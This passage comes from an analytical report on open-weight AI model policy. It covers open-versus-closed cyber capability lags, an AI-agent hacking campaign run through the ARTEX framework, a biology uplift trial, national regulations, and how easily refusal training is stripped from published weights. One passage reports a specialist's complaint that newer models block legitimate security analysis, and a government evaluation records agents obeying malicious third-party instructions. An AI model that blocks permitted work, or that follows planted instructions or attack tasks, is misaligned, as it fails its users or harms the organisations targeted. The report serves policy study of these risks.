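| GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026 | 11 | 6 steps |
| A search engine | Not measured | Probably a lot for a novice, little for an expert |

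The second row matters most for an ordinary criminal, who can buy access to a closed model but can't switch off its safeguards. The institutes disabled those safeguards to measure capability. That is the right way to see which developer is ahead, but it may understate how dangerous publishing a model's weights is in practice.

Open models already in circulation also reduce the risk that a new closed one adds. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models had caught up enough that limiting access to Anthropic's Mythos no longer mattered much. The Kimi K3 results a month later count against this. On one of the tests, ExploitBench, models try to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its own choice on the target, while the best closed models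 did so on 20 of the 41 on average.

A randomised experiment could supply the missing numbers. Researchers would recruit people of similar skill, give them all the same simulated network, and assign each person a search engine, a closed model with its safeguards on, an older open model or the new open model. The experiment would be slow and expensive, since each person might need days.

### How many months behind

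The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that the leading open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well and counts the months between their releases. The low end of the range comes from 70 short tasks with five attempts at each, on which GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The high end comes from tests in simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

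AISI puts more trust in the short tasks because it has only a few test networks, though a long attack on a network is closer to what real attackers do. The test networks are also easier to attack than well-defended real ones, because nobody defends them and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

Other estimates of the cyber lag are similar. Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the leading open model on its cyber index in October, six to seven months behind. Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months using 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Epoch found a shorter lag for general capability, averaging four months in the first part of 2026.

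Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Tests may also underrate open models, because people who run them through outside hosting companies may get a badly configured copy. Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 is a good reason to be cautious about single scores. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that, by the company's own figures, the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one public test of finding known flaws. On Epoch's broader index, however, it was months behind.

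A lag in months doesn't measure how much less an open model can do. Lyptus found that the length of hacking tasks the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If that continues, an open model 5.7 months behind can handle tasks about half as long. But progress isn't always steady. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, and AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will make the same jump.

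These measurements give moderate support to people who want staged release, since defenders with early access to closed models have a few months to prepare before open models catch up. Supporters of open weights can fairly reply that open models have so far followed closed ones on these tests. Neither side can work out the amount of harm from the lag alone, because harm also depends on who uses the models and what the models cost.

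### Attacks that used open models

In late October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described a campaign by Vapor Panda, its name for a hacking group linked to China. The group attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days, including foreign ministries and American defence companies, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The group used ARTEX, a program that gives language models hacking tools and splits an intrusion among several AI agents. The agents ran mostly on DeepSeek, and a person gave them instructions in Chinese at decision points.

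CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports about 140 compromised targets, but this includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person can type up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The techniques were familiar. Against a Greek government body, the agents used keys that were in a 2022 file and that the organisation had probably never replaced.

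This is fairly good evidence that current models let a small team attack many more targets, but weaker evidence against publishing weights. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the group ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines or paid for DeepSeek's online service. If it used the online service, publishing the weights made no difference. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* adds that ARTEX's documentation suggests it can also use models from Anthropic and OpenAI. To settle this, investigators would need to find out where the agents sent their requests.

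In NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, Charles Li of TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, says Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is relatively powerful and has few safeguards, while Western models take a lot more effort to misuse. TeamT5 had seen no incident involving Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers to run. AISI's prices fit this explanation. A long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could try about 70 times with the weaker model for the price of one attempt with the stronger one. The open model that does the most harm may therefore be a cheap one that would not stand out in a capability ranking.

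Attackers have used closed models too. The security firm TeamT5 found that one group had used Anthropic's Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company, and another security firm found that a seller of hacking tools had consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a think tank. Safeguards on closed models seem to make misuse harder, but nobody has measured by how much.

### What defenders have gained

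Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in July is the best-known defensive case. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events and, by its own estimate, did in hours what would usually take days. Because the company ran the model on its own machines, no stolen credentials left the company. It added that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Hugging Face is not alone in finding that safeguards can block legitimate analysis. A security specialist told SC Media that he still uses Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly block such work.

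Anthropic gave Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, access to Mythos Preview, a closed model. Mozilla then fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the increase to both better models and Mozilla's better methods of directing them. This is good evidence for staged release, because it shows that defenders can gain a great deal before anyone publishes comparable weights. But the model's developer chooses who gets access, and may never offer it to a small software project.

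Finding flaws faster protects people only if the repairs reach them. Aspen Digital concluded in August that the new models had sped up discovery but not repair. In October Epoch AI showed how attackers can exploit the delay. Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can read a repair before most users receive the update containing it. GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Closed models can do this too. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox repairs.

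Epoch's result fairly strongly supports Dario Amodei's doubt that broad access favours defenders, because the attacks worked on real software and used a model that anyone can download. But the result covers only one browser, and browser makers could respond by delivering updates sooner.

The wider disagreement is about how quickly defenders can respond. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Single cases won't settle this, but researchers could follow a large sample of hospitals and companies through several open releases and record how soon new attacks reach them and how long they take to fix the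 weaknesses.

### The biology trial

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended biology questions and on writing laboratory protocols. But making a biological weapon also requires laboratory work, and only one randomised trial has tested whether models help novices with that kind of work.

The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026. It asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use language models. Four of those 77 completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the other 76 (6.6 per cent).

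The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models may therefore have been anything from slightly unhelpful to very helpful.

The trial was too small to rule out an important effect on completing the whole sequence. If models doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, by the usual approximation, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. That is four times as many as Active Site had in each group.

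The result modestly supports the view that the models of mid-2025 added little danger in the hands of novices. It provides almost no evidence about the models of late 2026 or about people with some scientific training. The trial compared models with the internet, not open models with closed ones. A better trial would be larger, include participants with some scientific training, and compare a current open model with refusals removed, a closed model with its safeguards on, and the internet alone. As in the first trial, the tasks would have to be harmless substitutes for the dangerous ones.

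### Whether safeguards survive publication

The only safeguards that every user of an open model receives are those in its weights. The most common is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but it holds up badly. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites May 2026 tests of open models by the Financial Times and the security company Alice as evidence that users can often easily remove the guardrails. AISI says much the same about refusal training, and safeguards hardly impeded its own tests of recent open models. This is strong evidence that a decision to publish weights shouldn't rely on refusals.

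A developer can assume that the refusals will fail and measure what a malicious user could then do. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. It trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, and compared them with its closed model o3 and with other open models. The altered versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" level of risk in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss was slightly ahead of other open models on some tests, but OpenAI thought the difference was too small to matter much.

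The gpt-oss study supports the case for testing because it shows that an open model can pass a demanding test. It is reasonably good evidence about that model as of August 2025. But OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, and an independent team with the same computing budget might have found more.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. Researchers at EleutherAI and AISI removed material on biological threats from the training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The model resisted relearning the subject even when they trained it on 300 million tokens of such material. By the formula for training compute, that took:

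6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A company or a state could spend far more, so this is good evidence of resistance to amateurs but not to a well-funded group. The filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied with a question.

Filtering seems to work less well for hacking, judging by its modest effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro. That is unsurprising, because much of what attackers need to know about software is also needed to repair it. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving out offensive material was a good balance of cost and effectiveness, "but it's not perfect".

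Modular training, which Anthropic has studied with AE Studio, might avoid some of these losses. The developer trains the model so that dangerous knowledge collects in one part of the weights, then leaves that part out of the published version. Vetted laboratories could still use the complete model.

In an earlier experiment, researchers working with Anthropic trained a small model on Wikipedia in a way that let them remove its knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did for a model treated with a standard method of making models forget. The small model had 254 million parameters and Kimi K3 has about 11,000 times as many, so the result is weak evidence about how much the approach would help with frontier models.

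A more decisive test of both filtering and modular training would have independent specialists, with a generous budget, try to restore what the developer removed from a large model. If restoring it cost almost as much as training a new model, the safeguard would be very valuable. Even then, attackers could use an equally capable model without the safeguard if one was available for download.

### American evaluations of Chinese models

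The US government's testing centre, CAISI, has published several evaluations of Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method to get around refusals, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. AI agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions from a third party.

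The second finding is useful to a business, which would probably run the model largely as released. The first is much less informative about criminals, who can remove an open model's refusals whichever country it comes from. An American open model that scored 8 per cent would therefore offer little lasting protection. Critics also have some reason to suspect the presentation, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, announced the results as proof that American AI dominates.

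CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, the most capable Chinese model of its time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In the joint test of Kimi K3 eight months later, the institutes ran only a selection of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and their overall cyber score came from a single benchmark. They also stopped each attempt on the simulated network at 100 million tokens, which may have lowered the results of a model that uses many tokens.

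Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* rightly cautions that this doesn't show how reliably the model could attack real companies. Still, most of the test's limits would make the model look weaker than it is. The finding that it trailed the best American models is convincing because the gap was so large, but it doesn't show that the model was safe to publish.

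The institutes released their assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights. Moonshot published on schedule even though the institutes had found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The test gave defenders a few days' warning, but neither government had the power to make Moonshot wait.

### What a test before release cannot show

A test before release measures what a model can do with particular tools, a particular budget and the testers' current skill. Other people can later improve all of these without training the model. In the Lyptus study, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million increased the length of the hacking tasks it could complete from about 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours, measured by how long they take a person. ARTEX is an example of better tools, and attackers can connect it to models that are older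 than the version of ARTEX they use.

A test result is closer to a minimum than a maximum estimate of a model's danger. But a decision to publish weights has to remain sound even after someone fine-tunes a copy on data that didn't exist when the model was tested.

Examiners can allow for part of this by fine-tuning the model themselves, spending more than a typical attacker would, and refusing to approve a model that comes within a set margin of the limit. The size of that margin is a guess, because nobody has tracked how much a published model's abilities grow over several years. Researchers could start tracking this now by repeating the same tests every few months on models such as gpt-oss and GLM-5.2, using the best tools and fine-tuned versions available each time.

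Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August while selected security partners tested the model, which left time to warn organisations about existing flaws. A delay that short can't protect against flaws found later. The attacks that Epoch demonstrated in October start from repairs, so the same method will work on flaws that nobody has found yet, once their repairs are published. The risk depends partly on how quickly users receive those repairs, and no test in August could have established that for Firefox users in 2028. Epoch's test came too late to affect the release, but it gave browser makers a good reason to deliver repairs sooner after publishing them.

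## Why national rules differ

Officials in Washington, Brussels and Beijing have access to much the same evidence about open weights, but they have written very different rules. The differences are easiest to see when each set is applied to the same model.

### One model under five sets of rules

Suppose a company trains a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, 60 billion of them active for each token, on 40 trillion tokens. It then publishes the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. The usual formula gives:

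6 × (60 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This model is realistic, since Luong gives almost the same compute, 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and Kimi K3 has slightly more parameters. The table assumes that the company earns more than $500 million a year, because California's main duties apply only to companies above that threshold. The last row also assumes that the company is Chinese, because the draft catalogue covers only technology that leaves China.

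| Rules | What the developer must do | What decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Meet every duty for general-purpose models, including risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | Compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, which ends the open-source exemption |
| US federal policy | Nothing | Open release, since the voluntary review covers only closed models |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing | Compute below 10²⁶ FLOP |
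| South Korea's AI Basic Act | None of the safety duties for high-performance AI | Compute below 10²⁶ FLOP |
| China's draft catalogue | Obtain an export licence, which is automatic for an open release | More than two trillion parameters |

Only the EU would make the developer examine the model's dangers. China's draft covers the model too, but as far as the published text shows, the developer would only have to report the release.

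Changing one feature at a time shows how little the five systems have in common.

| Change to the model | Answers that change |
| --- | --- |
| The licence makes large hosts sign a separate agreement, as Kimi K3's does | China: the developer might need an ordinary licence |
| 25 trillion training tokens (9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | EU: only the copyright policy and the training summary remain |
| Both of these changes | EU: documentation and a European representative, but no risk assessment. China: perhaps an ordinary licence |
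| 280 trillion training tokens (1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | California: a published safety framework, a report on the model and incident reports. South Korea: safety duties |
| 1.9 trillion parameters in all, with 60 billion still active | China: no licence, unless the model ranks in the world's top ten or its training data is sensitive |
| The company keeps the weights private and sells access through an API | US: a voluntary review, if the model is capable enough. China: no licence |

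Changing this model's licence alone would not change the duties that apply to it in Europe, because its compute already disqualifies it from the exemption. The licence, which is very important in the European guidelines, would affect those duties only if the compute fell below 10²⁵ FLOP.

Keeping a model's weights private brings it within the scope of the American review but takes it out of the Chinese licensing system. American officials want to see what the strongest closed models can do before they are released. Chinese officials mainly want to know when technology leaves the country, and a foreigner who uses a model through an API never receives the technology itself.

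### Five explanations and what they predict

One explanation is market position. A country favours open release to win users while its developers are behind, and becomes more protective as they near the lead. Another is that governments restrict models once they see them as dangerous. A third is legal tradition. The United States protects speech and published information, the EU regulates product safety, and China licenses services. Governments may also protect open weights because their countries depend on foreign suppliers, or adopt whatever rules their own companies press for.

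China's draft and the American exemption for open models are the hardest cases, so they make the best tests.

| Explanation | Does it predict that China tightens as its models near the top? | Does it predict that the US exempts open models from testing? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market position | Yes | Yes, while American open models trail Chinese ones |
| Perceived threat | Yes, and most strictly for publication | No, once open models are dangerous enough |
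| Legal tradition | No, since the tradition hasn't changed | Yes after publication, but not before it |
| Dependence on foreign suppliers | No, since open release helps China cope with scarce chips | Yes, to encourage an alternative to Chinese models |
| Company pressure | No, since many Chinese developers gain from open release | It depends on which companies have influence |

### China's tightening

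Market position best explains the timing, because Beijing began to discuss limits only when Chinese developers had nearly caught up. Singer and Sheehan describe this pattern.

ChinaTalk notes that in recent years the government has mostly added to its export-control catalogue methods for processing rare earths and making magnets and battery materials, where China's dominance gives it leverage over other countries. The October draft covers AI, solar power and biomedicine. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that China "holds a growing edge" in all three. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said that China used to rely on imported technology and now exports it as well, so it has more to protect.

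Under the draft, whether a model needs a licence also depends on its competitive rank. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the test is whether the model is in the top ten "at the time of export". A model could therefore need a licence in March but not in June, because competitors had overtaken it, even though it was no less dangerous. In its questions and answers of 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced. This is what we would expect from a government protecting a lead. Someone who favours the threat explanation could reply that an outdated model adds little risk because attackers already have better ones.

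Other entries fit the threat explanation more clearly. The draft would ban the export of tools that generate malicious code and, Akin reports, of techniques for genetically modifying pathogens to make them more dangerous. ChinaTalk separates the AI entries that mainly protect intellectual property, including frontier models, from those that mainly protect state security. But Chinese leaders may not make this distinction. Xi Jinping said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security". The American order of June 2026 also combines the two aims. Its opening section, in the Federal Register (2026), includes promises to secure information systems and to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries.

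Neither explanation easily accounts for the automatic licence for open releases. A government afraid of misuse would be strictest about publication, because nobody can reverse it, and a government guarding a lead wouldn't let its competitors download the product. China may allow open releases partly because free models help it sell other things. When Xi praised open-source AI in July, three months before the draft, he linked it to AI moving "into the physical world". The Atlantic Council points out that this is where China's factories and robot makers are strongest. On this view, Beijing can give away models to support industries in which it already leads, and keep the power to stop if the models become the more valuable asset.

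China may also have been responding to Washington. Hsiao (2026) wrote on 8 July, in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, that Chinese limits would mirror recent American moves. The Commerce Department had restricted two Anthropic models on 12 June, and China's Ministry of Commerce was meeting Chinese companies around that time. The press reports don't give exact dates for the meetings. If the meetings began before 12 June, the American directive can't have prompted them.

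An earlier case suggests that Chinese officials were already trying to keep AI technology from foreign owners months before the American directive or Kimi K3. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up founded in China that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed. ChinaTalk connects this case to the new duty to register when a foreign company takes control of a listed technology.

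The evidence moderately supports the view that market position explains the timing and that fear of cyberattacks explains some of the bans. The evidence would be stronger if China had restricted an open release.

### The American exemption

Market position explains American policy less well. Meta's Llama was the most prominent open-weight series when NTIA advised against restrictions in July 2024 and when the Diffusion Rule exempted published weights in January 2025. Chinese developers then took the lead among open models, but the US government still did not restrict publication, so something more constant than market position probably explains the policy.

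Legal tradition is one likely reason national rules differ. American export law generally doesn't control information that is already public, and the Diffusion Rule extended this principle to published model weights. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) describes a further exemption for closed models trained with less compute than the most powerful published model. If anyone had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have become exempt. The drafters evidently saw little point in controlling a model when people could already download a more powerful one.

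But the tradition doesn't require the exemption that officials wrote into the August framework. The review takes place before release, when no weights are public. It is also voluntary, so officials could have invited open-weight developers to take part without breaking the June order's rule against mandatory licences.

The threat explanation fits even less well. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, and eight days later officials presented companies with a framework that left open models out. Just before this, Uren (2026) had written in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that both the American and the Chinese governments had signalled plans to restrict open weights. If fear of open models had been driving the framework, officials would probably have included them. They may have considered Chinese models the real threat and a voluntary framework useless against them.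 Axios reports that in 2025 the administration considered a different measure, an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

Company pressure is harder to judge because the companies disagree. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, argued after Kimi K3's release that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. The International Center for Law & Economics replied that he misunderstands how markets create value. Sellers of closed models probably did not dictate the framework, since it applies to them and spares their open competitors. Nvidia and Meta, however, got what they wanted. Crediting whichever companies won could explain any outcome, so anyone who attributes the rules to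 company pressure needs to specify in advance which companies have influence.

Officials could have exempted American open models to help them catch up with Chinese ones, or because they were listening to Nvidia and Meta, so the exemption alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The two explanations would predict different policies if an American open model became the most capable model in the world. If market position drives the policy, Washington would then start to protect that model, even though Nvidia would presumably still want it published. This can't be tested yet because American open models still trail the best closed ones.

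### Europe and the countries without a leading developer

Anu Bradford's *Digital Empires* (2023), the best-known comparative account of digital regulation, contrasts a market-led American approach, a state-led Chinese one and a rights-based European one. These categories describe the three systems well in general, but policy on open weights doesn't fit them neatly. The Chinese state left publication largely unrestricted for years, and the American government used a single letter to cut off foreign access to two commercial models.

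Legal tradition explains the form of the European rules. The EU regulates models much as it regulates other products, with duties that begin when a provider places a model on the market. European product law also normally treats free software more lightly. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. But tradition can't explain where the exemption for AI models ends. Negotiators didn't settle that limit until December 2023, after ChatGPT had alarmed legislators and Mistral had campaigned for lighter duties. The alarm probably helps explain why the heavier duties exist, and company pressure probably helps explain why they covered so few companies at first.

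Dependence on open models does not fully explain Europe's rules. European companies rely on these models and Europe funds them, but it also applies its heaviest duties to large foreign ones, including Chinese models that European businesses want. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* offers a way to reconcile these policies. It describes a "third stack", an alternative to the American and Chinese systems that middle powers could build from open models and varied hardware, and says that similar thinking informs the EU's regulation and its efforts at technological sovereignty. A third stack would work only if those countries agreed on common purchasing standards, but so far they mostly fund separate national projects.

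The explanation works better for smaller suppliers of AI. India, Japan, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates all leave publication free and pay for models or computing. South Korea does too, but its law fits several explanations equally well. Its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP keeps open models available to Korean businesses, as dependence predicts, and spares Korean developers, as company pressure predicts. Korean officials may also just have copied the number from the United States. Korea's treatment of a very large foreign open model would help distinguish the first two explanations. If Korea enforced its safety duties against such a model, it would be accepting a disadvantage to the businesses that use it, which dependence alone wouldn't predict.

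### Signs of convergence

President Biden's order of October 2023 used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to decide which developers had to report to the government. The same number later appeared in the Diffusion Rule, California's SB 53, Korea's decree and China's draft. ChinaTalk notes that the Chinese ministry said it had referred to international practice.

Sharing this threshold makes it easier for a company to know which laws might apply, but governments attach very different consequences to crossing it. A developer that does so has to publish a safety framework in California and manage risks in Korea, and would have to seek an export licence under the Chinese draft. The threshold has mattered little for open weights so far, because the largest Chinese training runs reach only about a fifth of it.

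Governments are also starting to assess models' capabilities directly, especially in hacking. The June order has the NSA set its threshold through classified cyber tests (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, 2026). China's draft singles out AI that finds software flaws, and the European Commission can designate a model for its capabilities even when its compute is low. This overlap is more substantial than a shared numerical threshold, because the three governments are worried about some of the same abilities. But other governments can't adopt a test that the United States keeps classified.

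International reports have brought countries closer in how they describe the problem. In February 2026, an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the second International AI Safety Report. It recognises both the benefits and the risks of releasing model weights openly, but doesn't recommend a particular policy. Its backers included China and the EU, but the United States declined to endorse this edition. In the same month, the Centre for Future Generations compared the EU, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and several international forums, and found no common standard for deciding when or how a developer should release an advanced model openly. The rules that the United States and China have drawn up since then don't set one either.

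The most important diplomatic step was the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then described its aims in a speech before he left for China. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that he said the two sides should have no illusions about their differences.

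Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. None of these accounts mentions an agreement on open weights.

Exchanging testing methods could still matter for open models, but neither government currently has a procedure for applying a shared test to them. The American review excludes open models, and nothing published so far suggests that a Chinese developer must pass a safety test to get the automatic licence. The warning channel might be useful sooner. If Chinese officials learned that attackers were using a Chinese open model against hospitals, they could tell Washington, and American hosts could stop offering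 the model the same day.
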